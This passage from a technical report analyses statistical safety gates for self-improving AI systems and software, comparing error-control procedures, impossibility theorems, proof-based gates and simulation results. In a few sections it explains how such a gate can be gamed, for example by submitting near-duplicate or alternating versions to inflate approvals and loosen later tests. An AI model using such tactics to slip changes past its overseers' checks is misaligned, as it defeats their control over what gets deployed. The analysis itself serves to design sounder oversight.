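Suppose the procedure has approved 200 small updates to a driving system's route planning, each on strong evidence, and the next candidate changes how the system brakes. Under the SAFFRON settings used above, the level for that test is 50 percent, so an unsafe braking policy could pass half the time. The guarantee would still hold, because one error among 201 approvals is a share of only 0.5 percent.

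Robertson and colleagues call this *piggybacking*. Later tests benefit from the success of earlier ones, and the error rate can rise sharply for a while even though the FDR over the whole stream stays within its limit. LORD is less exposed because its test level cannot exceed α, although an α of 5 percent may still be far too lax for brakes. The refunds in Kuang and colleagues' method reintroduce the problem. With full refunds and a spending fraction of 10 percent, the test level after 49 approvals is 25 percent.

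Ramdas, Yang, Wainwright and Jordan (2017) proposed two remedies. One is *decaying memory*, which counts recent approvals more than old ones. The operator picks a discount factor d slightly below 1, and an approval from k tests ago counts as dᵏ of an approval in both the numerator and the denominator of the unsafe share. With d = 0.99, an approval from 100 tests ago counts as 0.37, and all past approvals together can never count as more than 100. The discount also helps when a long run of failures has nearly used up the budget, because the operator can pause testing until the old charges fade.

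Decaying memory limits piggybacking but does not prevent it. With d = 0.99, a hundred easy approvals in a row still count as 63, and they can allow a lax test immediately afterward. The original version also assumes independence, though Zhang and colleagues have since built an e-value version that needs only conditional validity.

The other remedy addresses the danger directly by giving each test a *penalty weight* based on its importance. Suppose routine updates have a weight of 1 and the braking update has a weight of 20. If 99 routine approvals are safe and the braking approval is not, the plain unsafe share is 1 percent, but the weighted share is 20/119, or about 17 percent. A procedure that limits the weighted share must test the braking update more strictly. The weights may depend on earlier results, but the operator has to set them before seeing the candidate's test data, and so must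 recognize a dangerous change in advance. A safe approval with a weight of 20 also allows later tests to be less strict, and by more than a routine approval does.

Neither remedy caps the risk from any one test, but the operator can add a cap. Lowering a test's level never uses more of the error budget, so the operator can run LORD or e-LORD and still require that every braking update be tested at a level of 0.1 percent or lower. The operator needs such a cap, or a separate budget for dangerous changes, wherever a single unsafe approval could be catastrophic.

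### Trivial updates can inflate the number of approvals

If each approval increases the allowance, a manufacturer can benefit from updates that do nothing. How easily it can do so depends on the definition of "unsafe". Suppose the safety requirement is a fixed floor of 0.6 and the incumbent's performance is 0.9. A copy of the incumbent with one harmless change is safe and almost certain to pass. Under the LORD settings above, 19 such copies would raise the next test's level from 0.5 to 4.3 percent, and the manufacturer could then submit the update it cared about. A learning algorithm that proposes many near-duplicates has the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

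Requiring each candidate to beat the incumbent stops exact copies, but a non-inferiority margin still lets a manufacturer collect approvals without making progress. Feng and colleagues describe a manufacturer that alternates between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other. With a 5-point margin, one version might have 90 percent sensitivity and 86 percent specificity, and the other 86 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Each switch improves one measure and stays within the margin on the other, so the manufacturer can keep switching and gaining approvals. Comparing each candidate with every earlier version blocks exact repeats, but slight variants can still pass if there is enough test data.

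Feng and colleagues' answer is to let the allowance grow only with demonstrated improvements. An approved version becomes a *benchmark* if it also passes a stricter test against the previous benchmark, showing that it is better on at least one measure and no worse on any other, with no margin. They then define two ratios over a moving window:

- The *bad approval ratio* is the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks.
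- The *bad benchmark ratio* is the number of false benchmarks divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks.

The second ratio is needed because a false benchmark would inflate the denominator of both. Since every benchmark is also an approval, the bad approval ratio is roughly an upper limit on the unsafe share. If every update raised or lowered performance by one unit, a ratio below 0.5 would mean the current version is no worse than the original.

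The procedure controls these ratios in their mFDR form, with the expected value of the numerator divided by that of the denominator:

1. It tests each candidate for approval against every earlier approved version, as in the Bad Approval Count procedure.
2. It separately tests the candidate for benchmark status, using a second budget. Proving superiority takes more data, so the manufacturer can allow more time for this test.
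3. Before setting a level, it divides the levels charged to each budget by one plus the number of benchmarks in the window, and keeps both results within their limits.
4. It repeats the check for every shorter window, because benchmarks that count today will drop out of later windows while some of the charges remain.

Suppose the limit on the bad approval ratio is 0.2, and the window contains 40 approvals but only three benchmarks. The levels charged for approval may total at most 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 0.8. If every approval counted, they could total 0.2 × (1 + 40) = 8.2, and the manufacturer could raise this total at will by switching back and forth.

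A manufacturer could still divide one real improvement into several smaller ones and collect a benchmark for each. But the amount of data needed to demonstrate a gain is inversely proportional to the square of its size. To earn two extra benchmarks by splitting a 3-point gain into three 1-point gains, the manufacturer would need about nine times as much data for each step, or 27 times as much in total.

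## Whether a lifetime familywise guarantee brings improvement to a stop

A lifetime familywise guarantee has a fixed error budget, whereas under false discovery rate control approvals replenish the budget. If the significance levels of infinitely many tests add up to 5 percent, they must shrink toward zero, so later candidates need ever stronger evidence to pass. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) credits Ramdas and colleagues with the name *alpha-death* for this decline and for the failure to approve anything after some point. Improvement can stop entirely in one procedure for self-improving agents, from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), which skips the test and keeps the incumbent when a candidate's level is zero.

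Alpha-death is the main practical objection to a lifetime familywise guarantee, and Feng and colleagues cite it as their reason for preferring a finite window. Its severity depends on how much data each test can use.

### What a strict level costs

The example again uses the stream of 100 candidates, 60 of them safe. Each test is a one-sided normal test, which approves a candidate if its average result is far enough above the safety requirement. At the 5 percent level, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above the requirement. For 80 percent power, a safe candidate's true performance must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or about 2.49 standard errors above the requirement.

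Dividing a 5 percent budget equally lowers each level to 0.05 percent and raises the threshold to 3.29 standard errors. With the same data, the power is now

Φ(2.49 − 3.29) ≈ 0.21,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Safe approvals drop from 48 to about 13.

More data can restore the power. The safe candidate must now be 3.29 + 0.84 = 4.13 standard errors above the requirement, up from 2.49. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, testing at a level 100 times as strict takes (4.13/2.49)², or about 2.8, times as much data.

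Wu and colleagues give a formula that doesn't assume normal data. Each observation is the difference between the candidate's score and the incumbent's, and lies between −1 and 1. If the true gain is μ, the level is α and the operator accepts a probability η of missing the improvement, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality has enough data when

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/η))².

For a gain of 0.1 and 80 percent power, the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)] leads to the following sample sizes.

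| Test | Level | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any test at a constant level | 5% | 1,800 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3,300 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 5,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000005% | 9,300 |

The data requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so it rises slowly even though the level collapses. (Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious. A normal test would need only about 620 observations at the 5 percent level, even for the most variable data possible.)

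Suppose the system produces 1,800 usable observations a week. At a constant 5 percent level, it could test 1,000 candidates in about 19 years. Under the familywise schedule, the same tests would take about 56 years. The schedule therefore slows improvement considerably but doesn't stop it, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that operators weigh the slowdown as a mix of audit cost, delay and missed improvements.

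The size of the gains affects the data requirement more than the significance level does. The requirement is inversely proportional to the square of the gain μ, so halving the gain quadruples the data needed. Moving from the 5 percent level to the level of the thousandth test increases it by less. A mature system with only tiny improvements left will therefore improve more slowly under any error metric.

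An operator who cannot collect more data is much worse off. Wu and colleagues calculated the power of tests limited to 512 observations, each +1 or −1, for a candidate with a true gain of 0.1. The last column shows the highest power any test could have with the same level and data.

| Level | Power of their test | Best possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at every test | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Familywise schedule, test 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
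| Familywise schedule, test 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Familywise schedule, test 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Familywise schedule, test 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the loss comes from an inefficient test, but by the tenth candidate even the best test would miss the improvement about 85 percent of the time. About 1,700 observations would bring the best test back to 80 percent power.

### An impossibility theorem

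Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that the conflict is fundamental. The preprint sets two requirements for a gate that accepts or rejects a system's changes to itself:

1. The test levels must add up to a finite number, so that the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
2. The powers must add up to infinity, so that the system can keep accepting improvements forever.

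The gate sees certain features of each candidate. Safe and unsafe candidates have different distributions of these features, but the distributions overlap, so any rule that accepts some safe candidates will also accept some unsafe ones. From a standard inequality, Scrivens derives a limit on the power at each step:

power ≤ C × (level)ᵇ,

where b is below 1 and both constants depend on how far the two distributions differ. If both are normal, with means one standard deviation apart, one can take b = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.7. At a level of one in a million, the power is then at most 0.027 percent.

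The main theorem concerns *power-law* schedules, in which the level at step n is at most c/nᵖ for some p above 1. If the distributions do not differ too much, the limits on power add up to a finite number, so the second requirement fails. Under the schedule 0.05/[n(n + 1)], with distributions one standard deviation apart, the limits add up to about 1.1. That is the most improvements the gate would accept on average over its whole life, even if every candidate were safe.

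Scrivens concedes an exception for schedules such as 1/(n ln² n), which have a finite sum but shrink more slowly than any power law with p above 1. Under these schedules, the best possible gate can sometimes meet both requirements. Scrivens calls power-law schedules the practically relevant case, but the schedule Sengupta chose for SEA, proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), is one of the exceptions.

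A second theorem covers every schedule, but only over a fixed number of steps. With N steps, a total budget B and means s standard deviations apart, the expected number of accepted improvements is at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s).

Equal division achieves this maximum because each increase in a test's level adds less power than the one before. For a million steps, a budget of 1 and s = 1, the ceiling is about 87 improvements. But a budget of 1 allows one expected unsafe approval if every candidate is unsafe, which is far too loose to guarantee a low familywise error rate. With a budget of 0.05, the ceiling falls to about eight improvements.

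### The trade-off is fixed only if the evidence is

Both theorems assume that the trade-off between error and power is the same at every step, or at least never improves beyond a fixed limit. This is reasonable for a classifier that reads the same features from every candidate's parameters, but a policy test can collect more results about the candidate.

In a normal test with n observations, the separation s is the candidate's gain times √n, divided by the standard deviation of one observation, so four times as much data doubles s. The example with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level has s = 2.49. Its drop to 21 percent power is a move along Scrivens's curve, with s fixed.

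The next table compares Scrivens's ceiling for s = 1 with the result when each test gets enough data for 80 percent power. The budget is 1, and every candidate is safe.

| Steps | Level per step | Ceiling with s = 1 | Data per test for 80% power, compared with s = 1 | Expected approvals at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9 | 10 times | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 18 | 15 times | 800 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 33 | 21 times | 8,000 |
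| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87 | 31 times | 800,000 |

With 31 times as much data per test, the ceiling of 87 becomes 800,000.

A growing sample can meet both of Scrivens's requirements, even with a power-law schedule. Suppose every safe candidate has a gain of at least 0.1, and the operator uses the levels 0.05/[k(k + 1)] and the sample sizes from the Hoeffding formula. The levels add up to 5 percent and every test has at least 80 percent power, so safe candidates keep passing for as long as the learning algorithm proposes them. The theorem is correct but doesn't apply here, because larger samples push the two distributions further apart than any fixed limit.

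Scrivens claims that the impossibility holds under any "data availability". This is true for data used to train a classifier on fixed features, but not for new trials of the candidate. Scrivens also says the ceiling does not assume that the distributions stay the same, but the formula uses one value of s for all N steps.

The companion experiments don't fill this gap, because none of the gates tested followed a shrinking schedule with growing samples. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifier-based gates on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. All of them failed the two requirements, mostly because their error rates stayed roughly constant, and constant error rates add up to infinity. One gate, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, failed in the opposite way, by rejecting everything after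 step 42.

The measured separations are more informative. On three standard simulated control tasks they were between 0.059 and 0.091, so the features gave the gate almost no information. At a separation of 0.091, with 500 steps and a budget of 1, the ceiling is 1.3 approvals, compared with 1 from accepting candidates at random. For larger separations over 500 steps, Scrivens calculated ceilings of 15 approvals at s = 1 and 95 at s = 2, and the same formula gives about 435 at s = 4. The experiments are good evidence against judging a controller from its parameters, which none of the statistical approval procedures do.

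### The boundary result for fresh evidence

The revised Statistical Gödel Machine paper contains a related theorem, although neither it nor Scrivens's preprint cites the other. Wu and colleagues compare the actual probability of each possible set of test data with its probability under a reference in which the candidate brings no improvement. The ratio of the two is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose it never exceeds a constant C, in any test. If a test has level αₖ under the reference, its probability of approving the actual candidate is then at most Cαₖ. Adding up over all tests gives

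expected number of approvals ≤ C × (error budget).

The number of approvals is therefore finite with probability 1, and improvement eventually stops.

Suppose, for example, that each test consists of ten comparisons that the candidate can win or lose. A candidate with no advantage wins all ten with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.098 percent, which is the smallest p-value the test can produce. Under the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the significance level falls below 0.098 percent at the seventh test, and from then on a candidate can't pass even by winning all ten comparisons.

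With larger samples, the stop may be too distant to matter. For 512 observations of +1 or −1, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², and Wu and colleagues note that the resulting limit is useless for predicting when approvals will end. The power table is a better guide. Wu and colleagues also warn that declining power does not by itself imply a stop. If the power at test k were 1/k, it would be 0.1 percent at the thousandth test, but the expected number of approvals would still grow without bound.

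The two results agree mathematically. As the exponent b in Scrivens's inequality approaches 1, the inequality becomes power ≤ C × level, which is the step Wu and colleagues use. Their condition is stricter, and normal distributions fail it because their likelihood ratios are unbounded. But their conclusion holds for every schedule with a finite sum, including the slow ones that Scrivens's main theorem does not cover.

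Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rely on proof instead of classification. Wu and colleagues conclude only that one kind of testing must end, and state that lifetime error control "does not itself imply eventual stagnation". The second conclusion is better supported, because neither theorem covers the case in which the evidence per test grows.

### When every candidate faces the same benchmark

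Many self-improving agents cannot get more evidence, because their developers test every version on one fixed set of tasks. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out what is lost by controlling familywise error in this situation. Their procedure, REUSE, divides the error budget among all possible sequences of decisions, much as *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* does.

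If the benchmark has n pass/fail tasks, the candidate and the incumbent get different results on a share d of them, and the comparison has an error allowance δ, the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n).

With a benchmark of 10,000 tasks, a budget of 5 percent, eight candidates per round and d = 10 percent, the smallest detectable gain in the first round is about 1.2 percentage points. By round 200, after ten approvals, it is about 4.0 points. Much of the increase comes from the approvals, because each one multiplies the number of possible histories that the budget must cover. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of threshold rules, a comparable increase is necessary to prevent the learning algorithm from eventually finding a false improvement.

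Alpha-death is a real limit here, because once every remaining improvement is too small to detect, the system stops until somebody adds tasks. *Masked Erosion* (2026) describes a similar loss in a simulation with a fixed pool of tasks from AppWorld, a test environment for software agents. Dividing an error budget across generations removed most of the risk of wrong approvals, but also most small real gains. However, the system can run for a long time before it reaches this limit. In live runs of 200 rounds, REUSE finished within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing methods.

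### Keeping the levels up after approvals

The boundary result also assumes that the levels add up to no more than the budget in every history. A familywise guarantee does not require this, because a procedure such as Online Fallback can pass an approved candidate's level on to the next test.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, combine this method with growing samples. They train each candidate in a simulator and judge it by importance sampling, using trajectories that the incumbent collects in the real environment. The test is valid at every sample size, so the operator can keep adding data until the candidate passes or the test reaches a preset cap. If the candidate fails, the test of the next one starts with all the data collected so far. This reuse is valid only if neither those data nor the results of tests against the current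 incumbent have influenced the new candidate, so they train candidates in a simulator.

With a 5 percent budget, their levels rise from 1.25 percent at the first test toward 3.2 percent as long as every candidate is approved, so alpha-death does not occur during such a run. But if the first 20 candidates pass and the next one fails, the level falls from about 3 percent to 0.00025 percent. Under the Hoeffding formula, a test at the lower level needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same power, and the retained trajectories supply part of that data.

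Passing error levels on from one test to the next lets errors accumulate after the first. An operator who also wants to limit the expected number of errors must instead let the levels shrink and use larger samples.

### Gates that prove safety

Scrivens's own solution is a gate that accepts a candidate only with a proof that it is safe. If the proof is sound, the probability of an unsafe approval is zero, so the gate uses no error budget and can keep accepting candidates forever.

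The preprint's example is a *ball verifier* for a robot that must avoid obstacles:

1. Start with a controller that is safe in a fixed list of scenarios, and measure its margin m, the closest it comes to an obstacle in any of them.
2. Find a number L, called a *Lipschitz constant*, such that changing the controller's parameters by a distance x moves the robot's path by at most Lx.
3. Accept any candidate whose parameters are within a distance m/L of the original. Its path moves by less than m, so it cannot reach an obstacle.

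In the companion experiments, the controller with 240 parameters had a margin of 0.326 and an estimated L of 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 candidates, with no unsafe approvals. But those candidates were random changes about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. When Scrivens tested the verifier on changes of the larger size, it accepted none.

The operator can move further by checking an improved controller in full and then repeating the procedure around it. On a simulated robot arm, ten such rounds steadily raised the average reward. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin in a representative run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and the reward stopped rising after the sixth round. Improvement under a proof gate can also stall if the best policies lie close to the safety boundary.

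The zero error rate also depends on L being correct. Scrivens derived provable values of L for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but at that size the provable radius was only 0.00003. The runs with obstacles used estimates of L, and in one run of five the gate made 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens again used an estimate and checked safety with ten adversarial prompts. The gate accepted 79 percent of the training steps, and the full checks found no violations. With a stricter check of 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and the final model did not meet the safety requirement.

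Even a correct proof covers only the listed scenarios, and it suits some definitions of "unsafe" better than others. If "unsafe" means below a fixed floor, there is a margin when the current policy is well above that floor. But if it means worse than the incumbent, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine, the incumbent lies exactly on the boundary. The margin and the radius are then both zero, so the ball verifier cannot accept any change.

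## What simulations show about errors and the speed of improvement

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true quality of every candidate policy, so they can count the unsafe approvals, which an operator can never do exactly in a real deployment. They can also measure how much improvement is lost by using a strict procedure. In the existing simulations, the error metric often matters less than the size of the real improvements and which earlier version candidates are tested against.

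### Six approval rules for diagnostic software

Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that proposes a new version of a diagnostic classifier at every time point. The non-inferiority margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. They ran each scenario 50 times under six approval rules:

- Keep the original version forever.
- Approve everything.
- Test each candidate against the original version at the 5 percent level.
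- Test each candidate against the incumbent at the 5 percent level.
- Use the Bad Approval Count procedure (count control), with a limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 time points.
- Use the benchmark procedure (ratio control), with the same window and a limit of 0.2 on both of its ratios.

Three of the scenarios show most of the differences. In the first, which lasts 200 time points, each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates. In the second, the proposals improve for 15 time points and then alternate between 10 time points of decline and 10 of improvement. In the third, which lasts 20 time points, each proposal is 4 points better than the current version on both measures.

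| Approval rule | Slow decline: approved versions | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals in worst window | Rise and fall: mean sensitivity | Large gains: mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | – | – | 15 | 0.762 | 0.790 |
| Test against the original | 2.2 | 0.779 | 6.3 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| Test against the incumbent | 9.9 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
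| Count control | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.787 | 0.753 |
| Ratio control | 1.9 | 0.777 | 0 | 0.787 | 0.757 |

(The number of approved versions includes the original. Mean sensitivity is the average over the whole run.)

In the slow-decline simulation, the incumbent test approved about nine updates and let sensitivity fall from 0.79 to 0.72. Count control and ratio control each approved about one update and kept sensitivity near 0.78. The decline under the incumbent test is bio-creep, so it supports comparing candidates with every earlier version but provides little evidence about which error metric to choose.

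The second scenario shows the weakness of a fixed reference. The test against the original approved 43 versions, because once performance had risen well above the original, a version that lowered performance could still beat it. The incumbent test did best, with an average of 0.02 bad approvals, or one in 50 runs.

Fifty runs are too few to measure small error rates. A rule that makes no errors in 50 runs could still have a true error probability of almost 6 percent per run. The main evidence that count control and ratio control are reliable therefore comes from their proofs.

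### Why ratio control gained so little

Feng and colleagues designed the scenario with large gains to be difficult for the rules that control errors. Each proposal builds on the current version, so a manufacturer cannot make up for a rejected improvement by waiting for a bigger one. Mean sensitivity was 0.753 under count control, 0.757 under ratio control and 0.771 under the incumbent test. Ratio control, which lets the error allowance grow, therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between count control and the incumbent test. Feng and colleagues call its advantage over count control clear, but their table gives no standard errors for it.

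Ratio control multiplies the error allowance by one plus the number of benchmarks, but this run allowed very few benchmarks. Count control, ratio control and the incumbent test each approved only about three updates, because performance levelled off near 0.80 even under the rule that approved everything. The allowance under ratio control could therefore grow from 0.2 to at most 0.8, and only once little improvement was left. The first update faced the same allowance under count control and ratio control.

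Count control was also close to a lifetime guarantee in this scenario. Each candidate had three time points to pass, so the charge for the first test returned to the budget only at time 20, when the run ended. Because the budget was barely renewed, its limit of 0.2 kept the familywise error rate (FWER) to roughly 20 percent. Comparing 0.753 with 0.757 is therefore close to comparing a loose familywise limit with a ratio limit on a very short stream.

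In a fourth scenario, the manufacturer retrained a model on a growing dataset, and the gains became smaller over 40 time points. Under ratio control, a window often contained one benchmark or none, so the allowance barely grew. Mean sensitivity was 0.825 under both ratio control and count control, and 0.840 under the incumbent test. All three ended near 0.95. If a rule rejected a small gain, later proposals included that gain and further ones, until the total was large enough to detect. Approving everything gave the highest mean, 0.922, despite up to 3.8 bad approvals in a window, so most of those errors must have been small.

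One result for the large gains remains unclear. The preprint reports an average difference of 4 percent in final performance between ratio control and the incumbent test, but its table gives both a final sensitivity of 0.802. Even approving everything ends at 0.803 in that table, and the averages over the whole run differ by only 1.4 points. In the 2021 *Biometrics* version, Feng and colleagues repeat the 4 percent and move the table to the supporting information.

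### Familywise control against a plain 5 percent test

The 2026 experiments on the Statistical Gödel Machine use many more runs. In the first, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust one of its own settings, the number of intervals it uses to estimate an integral. Its performance is the share of 36 known integrals that it estimates within a given tolerance. They simulated 2,000 trajectories of 40 proposals each for two tolerances. Every candidate first went through a quick screening on eight problems. One rule approved every candidate that passed. Two others also required a confirmation test, one always at the 5 percent level and the other at the familywise levels 0.05/[k(k + 1)].

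| Tolerance | Approval rule | Trajectories with an error | Final success rate | Paired evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Confirmation at 5% | 0 | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Familywise confirmation | 0 | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0 | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Confirmation at 5% | 0 | 60.96% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Familywise confirmation | 0 | 60.96% | 1,021 |

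At the looser tolerance, adding a confirmation test eliminated the observed errors, whether the test used familywise levels or a constant level. Familywise control needed 8 percent more evaluations than the constant level and ended with a slightly lower success rate. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no errors, so both confirmation tests added evaluations without preventing any.

Every trajectory with an error at the looser tolerance contained at least one harmful update. Yet the final success rate under screening alone was only 1.8 points lower than under familywise control. The persistence argument for the FWER is weak in this experiment because each approval replaces the whole setting.

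The second experiment makes the tests harder. Each candidate has a known effect on performance. A quarter bring a large gain, 20 percent a gain of 0.05, 30 percent no change, and a quarter a loss of 0.10. The test can use at most 512 noisy results, each +1 or −1. Wu and colleagues ran the experiment once with the large gain set to 0.25 and again with it set to 0.10.

| Largest gain | Confirmation level | Trajectories with any error | Trajectories with a harmful error | Improvements approved | Total gain | Paired evaluations |
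|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% at every test | 3.95% | 0.05% | 5.36 | 1.303 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Familywise | 0.15% | 0 | 5.03 | 1.254 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% at every test | 3.95% | 0.05% | 1.30 | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Familywise | 0.15% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.031 | 6,737 |

Familywise control lost about 4 percent of the total gain when the largest improvements were 0.25, and about 74 percent when they were 0.10. In this experiment, no later proposal could make up for a rejected improvement.

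The loss from familywise control can also compound. In a variant where past gains make further large gains more likely, the total was 1.848 with the constant level and 1.768 with familywise control, a difference of 0.080, up from 0.049.

Only part of this is due to the familywise guarantee. The betting rule in the test was poorly suited to gains of 0.10. The schedule also divides the error budget among an unlimited number of tests, although each trajectory had at most 40. Splitting the budget equally over 40 tests would have given each one 0.125 percent, which is more than the schedule gave from the sixth test on.

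The rows with a constant level also test count control. With forty tests at the 5 percent level, the expected number of errors per trajectory is guaranteed to be at most two. The actual number was about 0.04, low enough to meet even a familywise limit of 5 percent. On average, 12 of the 40 candidates had no effect, and fewer than four of those passed the screening. The error rate implies that the confirmation test approved each ineffective candidate that passed screening with a probability of about 1 percent. An operator who sets budgets by nominal levels alone can therefore make the test much stricter than necessary.

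### Most of the avoided errors were harmless

In the runs with gains of 0.25, the constant level produced at least one error in 79 of 2,000 trajectories, and familywise control did so in three. Only one of the 79 contained an update that reduced performance. In the other 78, every error was a replacement exactly as good as the incumbent, which Wu and colleagues also count as an error.

A statistical test should produce this pattern, because a candidate with no effect sits on the boundary of the null hypothesis, where the test errs most often, while a clearly worse candidate rarely looks better over hundreds of trials. Familywise control reduced the FWER from 3.95 to 0.15 percent, but nearly all of that reduction had no effect on performance.

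Familywise control prevented 0.0005 harmful updates per trajectory and reduced total gain by 0.049. For the prevented harm to equal the lost gain, a harmful update would have to do about 100 units of damage, which is as much as 400 of the large improvements add. This estimate is based on a single harmful update, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also applies only to harms that show up in the average result, not to rare disasters.

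Sometimes enough evidence can be collected so quickly that the error level hardly matters. Wu and colleagues also ran a real learning loop with an image classifier, although it included only two confirmation tests. The training and development runs took 4.09 hours, while the two tests, each with 25,000 paired comparisons, took about 63 seconds of computing in total. The first candidate improved accuracy by 11.9 points and would have passed at practically any level. The second won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so it would have failed at the 5 percent level too.

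### What changes over a thousand tests

The large advantages of false discovery rate (FDR) procedures appear in simulations of much longer streams. Robertson and colleagues simulated a stream of 1,000 independent tests 10,000 times. In this report's terms, a safe candidate's true performance was on average 3 standard errors above the requirement, with some variation between candidates, and an unsafe candidate's was about half a standard error below it. They compared the power of several procedures as the proportion of safe candidates rose from 1 to 90 percent.

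Alpha-Spending, the familywise method, never reached 20 percent power. LORD was substantially more powerful except when safe candidates were very rare, and its lead grew as they became more common. SAFFRON overtook LORD once more than 5 percent of candidates were safe. When more than 70 percent were safe, SAFFRON also had more power than testing every candidate at the 5 percent level, which is possible only because it tests some candidates at levels above 5 percent. ADDIS, an FDR procedure that also ignores the weakest evidence, had still more power in most cases, because many unsafe candidates were clearly below the requirement.

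Testing every candidate at a constant 5 percent level, without any correction, kept the false discovery rate (FDR) below 5 percent only when at least about 30 percent of candidates were safe. When 1 percent were safe, the FDR reached 65 percent. All the other procedures kept the FDR within the 5 percent limit.

LORD's advantage comes from its budget rule, which keeps the sum of its test levels at or below α times the number of approvals. Over N tests with R approvals, its average level is therefore at most αR/N. Splitting the familywise budget equally gives each test a level of α/N, so LORD's average level can be up to R times as high.

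The next table applies this limit to the simulated stream. It assumes LORD could spread its whole allowance evenly from the start, so the real procedure does worse.

| Safe candidates | Power with equal familywise shares | Rough upper limit for LORD | Power at a constant 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 34% | 83% |
| 10% | 26% | 57% | 83% |
| 50% | 26% | 74% | 83% |
| 90% | 26% | 80% | 83% |

Equal shares outperform Alpha-Spending because they rely on the stream ending after 1,000 tests. An operator who knows roughly how many updates a system will receive can recover some power this way without weakening the guarantee. When 1 percent of candidates are safe, LORD would approve only three or four of the safe ones, so its advantage over equal shares is small.

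### How effect size decides what a strict level costs

A higher level helps only if the candidate would otherwise have failed the test. The table shows the power of a normal test for candidates whose true performance is a given number of standard errors above the requirement. The last three columns divide a 5 percent familywise budget equally.

| Standard errors above the requirement | Constant 5% level | 20 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
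|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 91% | 58% | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 99% | 88% | 76% | 54% |
| 6 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% |

A gain of 0.25 measured on 512 results is between 5 and 6 standard errors, while a gain of 0.10 is a little over 2. This is why familywise control reduced the total gain by 4 percent in the first case and 74 percent in the second, though both used the same budget and schedule. More data shrinks the standard error, which moves a candidate down the table.

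The constant 5 percent column also shows results at the highest level LORD can reach. For candidates 6 standard errors above the requirement, replacing a familywise guarantee with an FDR guarantee gains almost nothing, even over 1,000 tests. For candidates at 2 or 3 standard errors, it can multiply the number of approvals, provided that enough of them pass to replenish the error budget. When candidates are weak and few are approved, LORD can't raise its test levels much, although this is where the familywise levels reduce power the most.

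These power figures don't directly measure how fast a policy improves, because in the streams of Robertson and colleagues an approval does not affect the next hypothesis. A policy loop can improve faster than expected from its power if later candidates include the improvements that earlier tests missed, as in the growing-dataset scenario. It can improve more slowly if each improvement depends on the previous one, as in the large-gains scenario.

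### When the better policy changes over time

The simulations so far assume that a policy's true performance stays fixed. Feng and colleagues also let it rise and fall in cycles, with proposals that were worse than the current version on average. When every proposal stayed worse throughout the cycle, count control still made almost no bad approvals. When the cycles were out of step, so that a bad proposal looked better for a while, count control had an average sensitivity of 0.687 over the run, compared with 0.712 for never updating. Ratio control behaved very similarly. A smaller error budget does not remove this problem, because the proposal really is better on the data available for the test.

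A safety test doesn't necessarily slow improvement in a changing environment. In the simulated recommender system of Chandak and colleagues, dropping the test raised the improvement over the initial policy from 0.62 to 0.73 when users' tastes were stable. When tastes drifted slowly, dropping it lowered the improvement from 0.28 to 0.22 and raised the share of unsafe outcomes from 4.7 to 37.6 percent. At the fastest drift, the improvement was nearly the same with the test (0.18) as without it (0.19), because bad updates cancelled what the untested system gained by updating freely. The test applied a 5 percent limit to each update, so these results support having a test but don't favor any lifetime metric.

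### The comparison that is still missing

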